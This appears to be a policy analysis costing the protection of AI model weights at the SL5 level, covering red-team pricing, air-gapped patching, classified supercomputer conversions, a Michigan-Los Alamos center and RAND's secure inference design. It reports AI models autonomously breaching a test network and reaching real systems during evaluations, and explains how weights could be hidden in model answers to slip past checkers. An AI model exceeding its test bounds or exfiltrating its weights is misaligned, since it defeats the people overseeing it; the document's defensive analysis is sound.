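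Red-team firms seldom publish prices, but the length of the European test allows a rough estimate. Five people working full time for 12 weeks would put in 2,400 hours, which would cost about $625,000 at the $260 an hour the Defense Department assumes for outside security assessors. Planning and research on likely attackers would add to this, and people with experience in state operations probably charge more.

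| Frequency | Cost per year at $260 an hour | At twice the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every three years | $208,000 | $416,000 |
| Every year | $625,000 | $1.2 million |
| Every quarter | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |

Quarterly 12-week tests would take 48 weeks a year, so a center would in effect employ a permanent team. Hiring five people directly would cost about $980,000 a year, but RAND's benchmark calls for an outside team. CISA has traditionally not charged for its assessments, though a center can't count on getting one.

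Even a good commercial red team has far fewer resources than the attacker in the definition of SL5. Five people with $625,000 resemble RAND's third class of attacker, while the fifth class has 200 times as many people and 1,600 times the budget. Surviving the test is therefore good evidence that a center can resist a crime syndicate, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a state.

Nevo proposes to close this gap with quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The agencies would exploit undisclosed software flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and test what a rogue employee could do with a real login. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques. He would also require operators to fix critical findings quickly, which would add to the cost.

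A center can't buy such a test, because the agencies would have to decide that the center was important enough. They might also hesitate to use a secret flaw on a university's network, where the center's monitoring would record it. A national laboratory that already works with these agencies has a better chance. For a university, this part of the SL5 budget is best left blank, with a note that private spending can't fully replace the test.

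### How cheap AI attacks change the bill

AI has recently made one part of this testing much cheaper. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

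| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | None | None |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help, ran their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Progress was fast. Until April, no model had completed even the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

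Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favored the attacker: no security team was watching, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was also an ordinary type of company network, which the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls an "enterprise network" whose security design had been reviewed. To use a model this way against an SL5 center, an attacker would first have to get the model, or a link to it, across the air gap. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could breach such a center for $168.

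Technical skill has become a cheap part of an attack. RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for nearly six runs at the median price. Safeguards should stop that amateur from using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra for an attack, but a state can develop its own model or steal one. At a center that hosts a leading model, the model and the computers to run it are already inside the air gap, so an insider who could switch off the safeguards would not need to bring anything in.

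The same low price lets defenders test often. One run a week at the median cost would come to less than $9,000 a year, and one every night to about $61,000. Most of the expense is in building a network to test on. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. If a center assigned four engineers for five months to build a replica of its own network, their time would cost about $330,000, nearly 2,000 times the price of a median run. A replica is worth having because models can reach systems outside the test. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

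Someone also has to fix the flaws that the tests find, and attackers have the advantage at this stage. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A center could use its hosted model to read logs and sort alarms at little extra cost, without sending any data out. But the model would then help guard its own weights, which is a risk if it ever acts on its own.

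The speed of the attacks affects staffing more than the price does. If analysts work only nine to five on weekdays, nobody is watching for the 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, which is long enough for four median runs in a row. Each weeknight leaves a gap of 16 hours, slightly longer than one run. Replacing the on-call arrangement with two analysts around the clock costs about $1.6 million more a year, an expense that is much easier to justify after Zero Energy. A center that can't afford it could shut off access to the weights whenever no analyst is on duty.

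Reports of real attacks have only recently begun to catch up with the tests. In September, officials had not seen attacks increase as much as patches had. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 24 the NCSC had observed a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. Organizations that neglect basic security are therefore the most likely victims for now, so a center has good reason to secure its open cluster as well as its closed side.

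### Patching across an air gap

Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and software makers are issuing fixes at record rates. In early November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Nearly all large research computers run Linux. An engineer who spent ten minutes deciding whether each kernel patch mattered would need 167 hours to get through a thousand of them, about a month's work.

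After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An air-gapped center is fully cut off from the internet but will struggle to patch within hours, because staff have to download each update outside, check the vendor's signature and screen the files in the staging area. They then carry the update in, test it on a few machines and sign it before it may run next to the weights.

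Suppose each batch of updates takes two people three working days. Each employee works about 1,660 hours a year, allowing for the same absences as before.

| Batches | Staff hours per year | Full-time staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 576 | 0.35 | $68,000 |
| Weekly | 2,496 | 1.5 | $294,000 |
| Every weekday | 12,480 | 7.5 | $1.5 million |

Even if the center paid for enough staff to handle a new batch every weekday, each patch would arrive three days late, which would not meet the NCSC's advice. The center would also need a shorter process, and the obvious way to shorten it is to screen and test less.

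Delaying a patch is less dangerous inside an air gap than on a connected network, because an attacker needs an insider, a tampered device or an infected file that has passed the screening to use the flaw. A sensible compromise would be to patch the machines in the staging area and any encrypted links between sites as soon as possible, and to update the rest monthly unless a flaw would let an ordinary user take control of the system. Monthly updates also give an attacker who has compromised a software vendor fewer chances to get code across the air gap, 12 a year instead of 52 with weekly updates.

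## Two existing supercomputers moved to classified networks

Microsoft overhauled an entire supercomputer in Iowa to run an AI model for US intelligence agencies' classified work, and Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network for the same kind of use. Neither appears to have published what the conversion cost, but the public dates show how long the work takes for a host that already has most of what it needs.

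### Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4

In May 2024, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available on a cloud with no internet connection, for work with top-secret material. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The team started in 2022 and wasn't sure how to do it. According to Microsoft, no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before.

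The model was static, meaning it could read users' files but did not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not turn up in an answer to another. Accounts differ on whether agencies could train it further. Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) reports that they could not. But DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief whose team did the work, said they could fine-tune it. Fine-tuning would give a host another set of weights to guard.

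About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, through a network that only the US government can access. Microsoft did not have to build secure terminals for them, because the agencies already had their own. A university's users have no such network or terminals.

When the model went live, agencies could only test it. Chappell declined to predict when they could start real work, because the government controls accreditation. The approval came eight and a half months later. Microsoft announced in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) that the government had authorized its Azure OpenAI service under ICD 503, the intelligence community's directive for approving computer systems.

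| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Microsoft has finished building its Top Secret cloud and is seeking accreditation |
| August 2021 | The cloud opens with government authorization |
| Late 2022 | Work on the air-gapped GPT-4 begins |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 goes live for testing |
| January 2025 | The government authorizes the service for Top Secret work |
| February 2025 | The Defense Department authorizes it for Secret work |
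| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes available in both clouds |

The 18 months therefore leave out much of the wait. The project took about 26 months from start to authorization, and the cloud came earlier. In *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US Government data classifications*, Microsoft said it had recently completed construction and was working with the government on accreditation, which also took about eight months. By August 2021, Microsoft had authorization for the cloud's computer systems, buildings accredited under ICD 705 and direct connections to classified networks.

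Eight months is less than the 12 to 18 months that accrediting a SCIF typically takes. Microsoft had government customers waiting for the service and may have started the paperwork before construction ended, so a university should not plan on being as fast.

### The first model and the ones that followed

Later models seem to have been much easier to add. The January 2025 authorization covered the service through which users reach the models, rather than GPT-4 alone, and the service already offered a newer model, GPT-4o. Adding a new model to an approved service presumably takes less review than approving the service did. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) reports that by April 2025 agencies could also use the service for Secret work under Impact Level 6, which the complete SL5 standard will build on.

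Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) described GPT-5.2 as the company's newest OpenAI reasoning model and said that customer demand had sped up the release. It did not say how long the work took. Microsoft then added three GPT-5.6 models to Azure Government in September, according to its newer *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Azure Government is separate from the Secret and Top Secret clouds, which the newer announcement does not mention. GPT-5.2 may therefore still be the newest OpenAI model in the classified clouds, although Microsoft may not announce every addition.

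Microsoft has not published the size of its team, but a hypothetical example shows how much less later models could cost than the first. If 30 engineers worked on the first model for 18 months, at the $196,000 a year assumed earlier for a cleared administrator, their time would cost $8.8 million. If six engineers then needed two months for each later model, their time would cost $196,000 per model, about one forty-fifth as much. A center could add four models a year for less than $800,000.

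The updates stay this cheap only while the machine can run the new models. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* describes adding NVIDIA's H200 chips to both classified clouds, so Microsoft has had to buy hardware as well as load new weights. A research center would also have to repeat its hardware checks for each new batch of chips.

The wait for approval may have cost more than the engineers' labor. A $200 million machine with a five-year life loses about $3.3 million of its value each month, so eight and a half months of nothing but tests would use up $28 million, three times the labor cost in the example. The security premium does not include this loss, because the center pays for the machine either way. Still, the loss is a good reason to settle as much of the accreditation as possible before the computer arrives.

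### How Venado moved

Venado is closer to an ordinary research computer because scientists used it for open research before the move. It arrived at Los Alamos in March 2024 and opened in April. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine an ordinary processor with an AI chip, and 920 superchips with only ordinary processors.

The laboratory put Venado in an existing building, the Nicholas C. Metropolis Center. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the center's machine hall covers 44,000 square feet and held six supercomputers in January 2026, with space for two more. At the building prices discussed earlier, not needing a new hall saved Los Alamos tens of millions of dollars compared with a university starting from nothing.

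On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. Researchers from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) said that OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the installation and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

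The weights arrived in May. Vox reports that an OpenAI representative came with armed security and carried them in locked metal briefcases. This is a sensible way to get a model across an air gap, but someone could also steal weights by carrying them out on a drive. Guards at an SL5 center have to prevent this because a bandwidth cap only limits transfers over the network.

By August 28, 2025, Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and its parent agency, NNSA (2025). That was seven months after the agreement and 16 months after the machine opened. The date of the network move is less certain. The laboratory said in May that the move was under way and in late August that it had happened "earlier this year," while Vox puts it in August. If Vox is right, the weights reached the laboratory about three months before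 Venado joined the classified network.

### Was the move always planned?

Seven months understates the work if any preparation began earlier. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), associate director Mark Chadwick said the plan had always been to move Venado to the secure network, and that the move "happened quickly" because of the pace of AI.

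In the summer of 2024, Jim Lujan, who managed the laboratory's supercomputing program, described a smaller plan. He said one goal of buying Venado was to eventually move part of it to classified work. Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) adds that the laboratory had no timeline for this and expected a separate system with NVIDIA's Hopper chips for classified AI that October.

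Both accounts can be true. The laboratory seems to have bought Venado with classified work in mind, then moved more of the machine, and sooner, than it had expected. The preparation therefore began before the purchase, and the seven months cover only the last stage. A university that bought its computer for open research, perhaps partly with money from individual faculty members, would have to start at an earlier stage. It might also need those faculty members' consent.

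Splitting the machine, as Lujan described, would let some open research continue, but a center would have to duplicate or separate the storage, internal network and management software that the nodes share. Los Alamos does not appear to have explained why it moved the whole machine instead.

### Who lost access, and what replacing it costs

Vox reports that the move cut off several scientific projects still in progress, but doesn't say how many or which. During its open year, Venado supported research on materials, disease treatment and the power grid. One team used it to train a 3-billion-parameter AI model that predicts how materials break, but ran most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, a Los Alamos supercomputer for open science. Researchers who trained large models on Venado therefore probably lost more than those who ran ordinary simulations. Scientists without clearances lost all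 access to Venado.

Los Alamos National Laboratory is buying a new machine, Vision, for unclassified work. Vox cites the lost projects as a big reason for buying both Vision and Mission, the classified computer discussed earlier. That explanation fits Vision better, since the laboratory says Mission will replace an older machine, Crossroads.

Vision is also arriving later than the first reports suggested. In August 2025, the laboratory planned to have a new AI machine for basic science in 2026, and Vox expected Mission and Vision in the summer of 2026. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) puts full deployment of the two in 2027 and 2028. Researchers doing unclassified work will therefore be without a full replacement for at least 16 months, and possibly for more than three years.

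Venado's price is not public. When the machine opened, a spokesman said Los Alamos typically does not disclose contract values, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos unveils new supercomputer*. The earlier hypothetical $200 million machine had 4,000 AI chips, or $50,000 per chip with everything else included. At that rate, a machine with Venado's 2,560 AI chips would cost about $128 million. HPE, which is building Mission and Vision, says they are part of a $370 million Energy Department investment, but that total does not show what either one costs.

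If $128 million is roughly right, replacing the open machine would cost several times as much as 10,000 square feet of shielded office space. A university that converted its only large computer would have to pay for a replacement or leave its scientists without one. It would do better to buy a second machine for the protected side from the start, because that would cost about the same as a later replacement and nobody would lose access in the meantime.

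Venado was still on the secure network when Vox visited in January 2026. It had fallen from 19th to 22nd in the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Scientists at all three laboratories were using the AI model from their desktop computers, and Gary Grider, who directs supercomputing at Los Alamos, said he was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on it.

He also said supercomputers there now last three to five years, down from five or six. At that rate, Venado would retire between 2027 and 2029. These short lifespans make slow conversions expensive. If a university installed a computer with a four-year life and then took the 26 months that Microsoft needed, more than half of that time would pass before protected work could begin.

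### What both hosts already had

Microsoft and Los Alamos started with things that a university would need years to get or could not get at all. The last column uses the estimates from earlier sections.

| Requirement | Microsoft | Los Alamos | A university without classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sponsor | Intelligence and defense agencies, as customers | NNSA, its parent agency | Hard to get for commercial weights |
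| Accredited buildings | In use for its Top Secret cloud since 2021 | A computing center that already held nuclear weapons data | 24 to 30 months to build and accredit |
| Classified network | Connected since 2021 | Already in use for weapons research | None without a sponsor |
| Cleared staff | Already running its classified clouds | Already working at the laboratory | About 11 months for each new hire |

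The Microsoft entry is less certain than the rest because the company does not appear to have said whether the Iowa site was one of its Top Secret cloud's accredited buildings. If it was not, some of the 18 months may have been spent on the building.

Los Alamos was probably faster than Microsoft partly because Microsoft went first. By January 2025, OpenAI's models had already run in isolation for eight months, and Microsoft was helping with the installation. Los Alamos also had to serve only three laboratories under one agency, while Microsoft was building a service for many agencies. A university would benefit from this experience too, but only with the software, and would still have to wait for its rooms and staff.

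The dates are therefore lower bounds for a university that wants government approval. Building and accrediting its rooms would take 24 to 30 months, and it could prepare the software during that time. If the government then took eight months to authorize the computer, the total would be 32 to 38 months, not counting the search for a sponsor. A center that started in January 2027 would finish between September 2029 and March 2030, after the SL5 task force's target. A partner laboratory could supply some of what the university lacks, as Los Alamos might for the University of Michigan.

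A university that certified its own rooms and systems might finish sooner, but it could not connect to a classified network, so it would have to provide every secure terminal itself.

### Why neither conversion is a price for SL5

Neither Microsoft nor Los Alamos has claimed to meet SL5, and both conversions came before the first draft of the standard. Their main purpose was to protect the government's secrets, and any protection for the model's weights is a side effect. Microsoft's assurances to its customers are mostly about their data. It says that questions and answers stay inside the Top Secret cloud and that OpenAI cannot see them or train on them.

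Both hosts have an air gap, secure buildings and cleared staff, which still cover much of SL5. But neither has described a hardware limit on outgoing data, eight independent security layers or regular inspections for hidden devices, though they may have some of these without disclosing them. Venado's chips are a clearer gap, since they are a generation older than NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which already fall short of the SL5 draft. Meeting the draft would probably require replacing Venado.

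Vox reports that Los Alamos keeps some nuclear data on magnetic tapes in its computing center because the data is too sensitive for an accessible network. A host could store spare copies of a model's weights the same way, but the copy used to answer questions has to stay loaded on a running machine that thousands of people may be able to reach.

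## The University of Michigan and Los Alamos computing center

When Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, scientists without security clearances lost access to it. The laboratory and the University of Michigan now plan a center that would avoid this problem by housing open and classified research in separate halls on one site. Neither partner appears to have proposed hosting AI model weights there, but the center is the closest public example of an academic computing center with a classified section.

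### What the partners want to build

The site is in Ypsilanti Township, which has 54,000 people and is in the same county as the university's Ann Arbor campus. On its project page, the University of Michigan describes two facilities. The federal facility will be 240,000 square feet, and its work will include classified research. The academic facility will be about 50,000 square feet, for researchers who will publish their results. Together they will draw about 50 megawatts at first and up to 100 megawatts several years later.

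Los Alamos will get most of the power as well as most of the space. In December 2024, Government Technology's *State Board Approves $100M for U-M Supercomputing Lab* put the academic building at 10 megawatts and the Los Alamos building at 100, together slightly more than the partners now plan for the whole site. World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition to approve Los Alamos nuclear weapons data center* (2026) puts the laboratory's share at roughly 90 percent, which would also leave the university about 10 megawatts.

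Los Alamos searched nationwide for a site because it has run out of room for large computers in New Mexico. It chose Michigan partly for the power grid and water supply. The university first looked for a site on its own campus, but the power lines there could not carry the load, according to The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*. Any campus that wants to host large AI models may face the same limit before it starts work on security.

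### Who pays, and who has committed

The university lists four sources of money: $300 million from Los Alamos, $220 million of its own, $630 million in financing that it will help arrange, and $100 million from the state. It is responsible for $850 million, or 68 percent of the total, while Los Alamos gets 83 percent of the floor space. Rohde (2026), a historian at the university, points out in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* that $850 million is more than the $699 million the university invested in all its research in fiscal 2025.

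Repaying the $630 million over 30 years at 5 percent interest would cost about $41 million a year. Los Alamos will be a tenant, according to Nissen (2026), in *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback*, so its rent might cover the payments. Rent would also explain why Government Technology expected Los Alamos to pay $685 million for its building, more than twice its direct contribution, but nobody appears to have published a lease.

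On November 19, 2026, the university's regents voted 7–1 to approve $785 million in construction costs. Los Alamos has not committed any money yet. A laboratory spokesperson said that any funding requires a separate agreement (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). NNSA's budget plans for the coming years do not include the classified center. The state grant was still not final in October 2025, nearly ten months after legislators approved it (Gardner, 2026).

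If Los Alamos withdrew, the university would have to find another $300 million or shrink the project, and a hall designed for weapons research might suit few other tenants. A center that upgraded to host an AI company's model weights would run the same risk unless the company signed a contract before the work began.

### Does the total include computers?

The $785 million equals the sum of the 2024 construction figures, $100 million for the academic building and $685 million for the Los Alamos building. The partners do not appear to have explained the other $465 million. Land accounts for very little of it, since Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* lists purchases of $1.5 million and $5.2 million. The university is also paying for a dedicated electrical substation, but its price is not public.

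The project's $1.25 billion total probably leaves out most of the computers. If each AI chip drew 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 50 megawatts would run 25,000 chips. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, those chips would also cost $1.25 billion. The unexplained $465 million could pay for a machine for the university, since 10 megawatts would run 5,000 chips costing $250 million, but it would not buy another El Capitan, which cost $600 million.

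The state grant covers site development, construction and related work, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Final Legislative Transfer Package* (2024). In a July letter to Congresswoman Debbie Dingell, university president Domenico Grasso (2026) and Los Alamos director Thom Mason wrote that the laboratory had not finalized or budgeted its computing plans "beyond the next machine."

### What the space and power cost

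The table combines the 2024 construction costs with the current floor areas and a 90/10 split of the power.

| | Academic building | Los Alamos building | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $100 million | $685 million | $785 million |
| Floor area | 50,000 sq ft | 240,000 sq ft | 290,000 sq ft |
| Power at full capacity | 10 MW | 90 MW | 100 MW |
| Cost per square foot | $2,000 | $2,854 | $2,707 |
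| Cost per megawatt | $10.0 million | $7.6 million | $7.9 million |

At the full $1.25 billion, the center would cost $4,310 per square foot and $12.5 million per megawatt, or $25 million per megawatt of its opening load.

Comparing the prices of the two buildings does not isolate the cost of security, even though only the Los Alamos building is for classified work. The Los Alamos building costs 43 percent more per square foot than the academic building but 24 percent less per megawatt. At the academic building's price per square foot, an ordinary hall of the same size would cost $480 million, which implies a security premium of $205 million. At the academic building's price per megawatt, it would cost $900 million, which implies a premium of minus $215 million. The Los Alamos building has almost twice as much power per square foot, which raises its cost for reasons unrelated to security.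 It is also much larger, and any savings from its size would make any security premium look smaller.

The Army Corps of Engineers' ratios for SCIFs allow a rough check. At the Texas office price used earlier, protecting a building this large would add $240 million without shielding or $368 million with it. Subtracting these amounts from $685 million leaves about $1,850 or $1,320 per square foot, respectively, for everything else, compared with $2,000 at the academic building.

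The budget could therefore barely cover unshielded protection. Full shielding looks hard to afford unless Los Alamos secures only part of the building or pays for the protection separately. The Energy Department has its own rules for nuclear weapons data, so the hall may not have to be a SCIF. If it does, the $685 million figure may be too low, because it dates from a month before the shielding rules changed in January 2025.

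### Where the delay came from

In February 2025, the University of Michigan (2025) expected construction to begin in 2026 and the building to be fully operational in 2030. It now expects construction to begin in late 2027, one to two years later than planned, and only initial operations to begin in 2030. Giella gives 2031 for the opening.

| Date | Step | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The partners begin a five-year collaboration | None |
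| October 2024 | Regents approve a 20-acre site and a separate plot for a substation | None |
| December 2024 | The partners announce the center | None |
| Early 2025 | The substation plot proves unsuitable | Power |
| June 2025 | Regents approve the purchase of 124 more acres | Power |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | The university reviews another site, Willow Run | Site, local opposition |
| April 2026 | The local utility bars new water service to data centers for 12 months | Water, local opposition |
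| August 2026 | The university chooses its original location on Textile Road | None |
| September 2026 to March 2027 | Environmental studies and site-specific design | Site |
| Late 2027 | Construction begins | None |
| 2030 | First operations | None |

The review of Willow Run, the site of a wartime bomber factory, took the longest. Township leaders preferred Willow Run to Textile Road, but the university rejected it because of contamination and complicated ownership. Designers kept working until April 2026 on plans that did not depend on the site, so the review probably delayed the project by less than the 12 months it took. Unless the utility extends it, the water moratorium will expire in April 2027, before construction begins, so it may not delay the project.

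The university avoided a zoning dispute because local zoning rules do not apply to it. A private host would not have this exemption, and the university could lose it. In June, Democrats in the Michigan House introduced a bill to end the university's power to bypass local rules.

Security caused none of the published delays, probably because the partners have not reached the security work yet. Los Alamos has no budget for its half and has not signed an agreement. The public timeline gives no dates for accreditation or for connecting to a classified network. If construction took two years and accreditation then took the usual 12 to 18 months, classified work would begin between late 2030 and mid-2031. If accreditation went more slowly and took 24 to 36 months, classified work would begin between late 2031 and late 2032.

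Even if the university keeps to its schedule, at least five and a half years will pass between the start of the collaboration and the first operations. The earlier estimate for a university that already had a site was 32 to 38 months. A center that needs only a few megawatts, and already has that power on campus, could avoid much of the extra time.

### The fear of becoming a target

On March 31, 2026, the township board voted to oppose a Los Alamos nuclear research facility anywhere in the township. In its resolution, the board called the project a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk." The same month, 404 Media published a story about local fears of Iranian drone strikes.

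Grasso and Mason replied that no state or federal agency had classified the center this way and that the phrase came from the township. They added that the phrase should not suggest a known or imminent threat, because the center would be for scientific research and would hold no nuclear materials.

This answers the claim that the center has been labeled a target, but a foreign state can take an interest in a building that no US agency has classified as one. ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that a Los Alamos deputy director said at an open house that nuclear weapons research would be a big part of the center's mission. Espionage is a more plausible threat than a drone strike, at least in peacetime. The weights of a leading AI model would give a state another reason to spy, so other campuses that offer to host them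 would probably face the same objection.

The center would also be easy to interrupt. One substation will supply the whole site, and the university has limited backup generators to 10 percent of the load. That is probably enough for alarms and door locks, but most of the computers would stop if the substation failed. More backup power would make the center harder to sabotage, but it would also add to local opposition. Allnutt (2026) reports in *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project* that opponents also object to generator emissions, noise and risks to the Huron River.

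The university says the center will not draw water from the river or discharge into it, and that from 800 to 900 feet away the center will be about as loud as a quiet conversation. At full capacity the center could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day, although the university is considering cooling systems that would use less. The university has also promised the area $5 million over five years. Township officials vowed after the vote to keep fighting, according to *‘We don't want your community benefits’* (Allnutt, 2026).

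### Badges, cameras and guards

The university tells residents that security will resemble that of other research campuses and national laboratories, with badged access, cameras, on-site security staff and unspecified "other measures." It also says that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong at specialized federal sites, not in university research environments. On the same project page, however, the university allocates 240,000 square feet to work that includes classified research, which is consistent with that statement only if classified information does not count as sensitive.

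A classified hall needs much more than badges and guards, and if it is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), cameras are not allowed inside. The university is probably describing only the measures the public will see, since NNSA is unlikely to let Los Alamos keep weapons data behind ordinary campus security.

The plan for guards is still vague. Grasso and Mason wrote in their letter that campus police would protect the site, behind an "unobtrusive" perimeter, in coordination with Los Alamos, the county sheriff and the state police. They left response procedures and the division of duties to later talks. Four guard posts outside the building would cost about $2.2 million a year at the rates assumed earlier, and it is unclear from the letter which partner would pay.

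Steven Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, told The University Record that the center would meet the same standards as any other university building. The classified half will presumably also need a construction security plan. Los Alamos could pay the university to carry out the plan or fit out the interior itself, and that choice would determine whose budget includes the cost.

Staffing looks easier. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) describes a plan to lease 11,800 square feet of offices in Ann Arbor for about 75 people, most of them existing laboratory employees. Los Alamos has more than three years before the center opens, which is ample time to get clearances for new hires.

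According to Rohde, university officials admit that they will most likely not know what Los Alamos does in its half. This would be a serious weakness in a neutral host for AI models, because the university would own the building but could not check how its tenant used a model inside.

### What would reveal the security premium

The $1.25 billion total has not changed since December 2024, even though the university has bought more land and reconsidered the cooling, and the design is still unfinished. The total looks more like a planning figure than a sum of itemized costs. Even a final construction price would exclude the annual costs of security.

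An itemized construction estimate for the Los Alamos building would show most of the one-time extra cost of security if it listed shielding, secure doors, alarms and security labor separately from ordinary power and cooling. The agreement that Los Alamos and the university have yet to sign should show who pays for these items and for the guards. NNSA's budget request could show some of the annual costs once the agency adds the center to its plans.

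The estimate could be ready by July 2027, when the university expects to have finished the design and begun buying. The partners would probably withhold the details, but they could publish the total cost of security without drawings or room locations. Other centers could then use a real price in their planning, and an attacker would learn very little from it.

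## RAND's design for a secure inference data center

The center planned in Michigan would serve many researchers who write and run their own programs. In August 2026, RAND proposed a facility with a much narrower job, which it calls a secure inference data center and designed to meet SL5. The facility would run finished AI models to answer questions (inference) but would not train them. The summary of the design gives no price, floor area or construction schedule, but it shows how much easier SL5 becomes when an operator gives up most of the ways people use a model.

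### How the design works

Some of the thinking behind RAND's August design appeared four months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), which described how to protect an AI data center against a state. Comer works at RAND, and the paper's choices closely match those in the RAND design. Comer and Young used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an operator must prevent instead of a list of threats. They listed the steps a data center performs, cut every step and feature the task did not need, and worked out how the remaining parts had to behave.

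| Topic | Decision | Likely effect on the operator and users |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Answers may arrive hours later |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Nobody logs in remotely or installs packages |
| Design | Custom, for one purpose | The operator cannot buy a standard cluster |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Few deliveries and spare parts |
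| People | Minimal presence on site | Repairs may have to wait |

Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside." This is a reason not to convert an ordinary research cluster, which has to run whatever workloads its users bring.

RAND's design divides the facility into separate realms and strictly controls what passes between them. For example, a question might arrive as plain text in an outer realm, where a checker examines its length and format before it crosses a one-way link into the realm that holds the model's weights. The answer would leave over a second one-way link, and another checker would examine it before release.

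The one-way links are data diodes, devices whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a light sensor at the other. A firewall is weaker because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software could change its rules, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026).

A diode can provide the guarantees of two older security models. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a system that cannot send anything out keeps its secrets even after an attacker takes it over. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems cannot corrupt a system that receives nothing from them. An AI model that answers questions has to both receive and send data, so the facility as a whole gets neither guarantee. An attacker could in principle use a malicious question to take over the computer that runs the AI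 model, then hide pieces of the weights in its answers.

Individual parts of the design can still get one of the guarantees. For example, a data diode can send activity logs to a separate network, where an intruder on the sending side cannot edit them, as RAND's 2024 benchmark suggested for SL4. The model's answers still need a checker and a limit on how much data may leave.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component meets its specification for every possible input, is most useful for these checkers. Suppose a checker may pass on only messages of up to 4,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100. There are 10^8000 possible messages of the full length, too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. Such proofs are practical only for small components, and Nevo says the code at a leading AI company can run to billions of lines, which helps explain why RAND wants so few features.

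A proof covers only the properties in the specification. A checker that enforces the character limit perfectly would still let through an answer in which a compromised computer had hidden data in its choice of words. Stealing the weights this way would be slow. Under the earlier cap of 1 megabit per second, an attacker who could hide only one bit in each word of readable text would need about two and a half years to extract a compressed 200-gigabyte copy, instead of 18.5 days at the full rate.

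Fixed software keeps attackers from getting in through updates and spares staff from carrying patches across an air gap. But any undiscovered flaw stays in place, so this approach makes sense only if the software is small and attackers can hardly reach it. A new model that needed different software would presumably require another round of verification.

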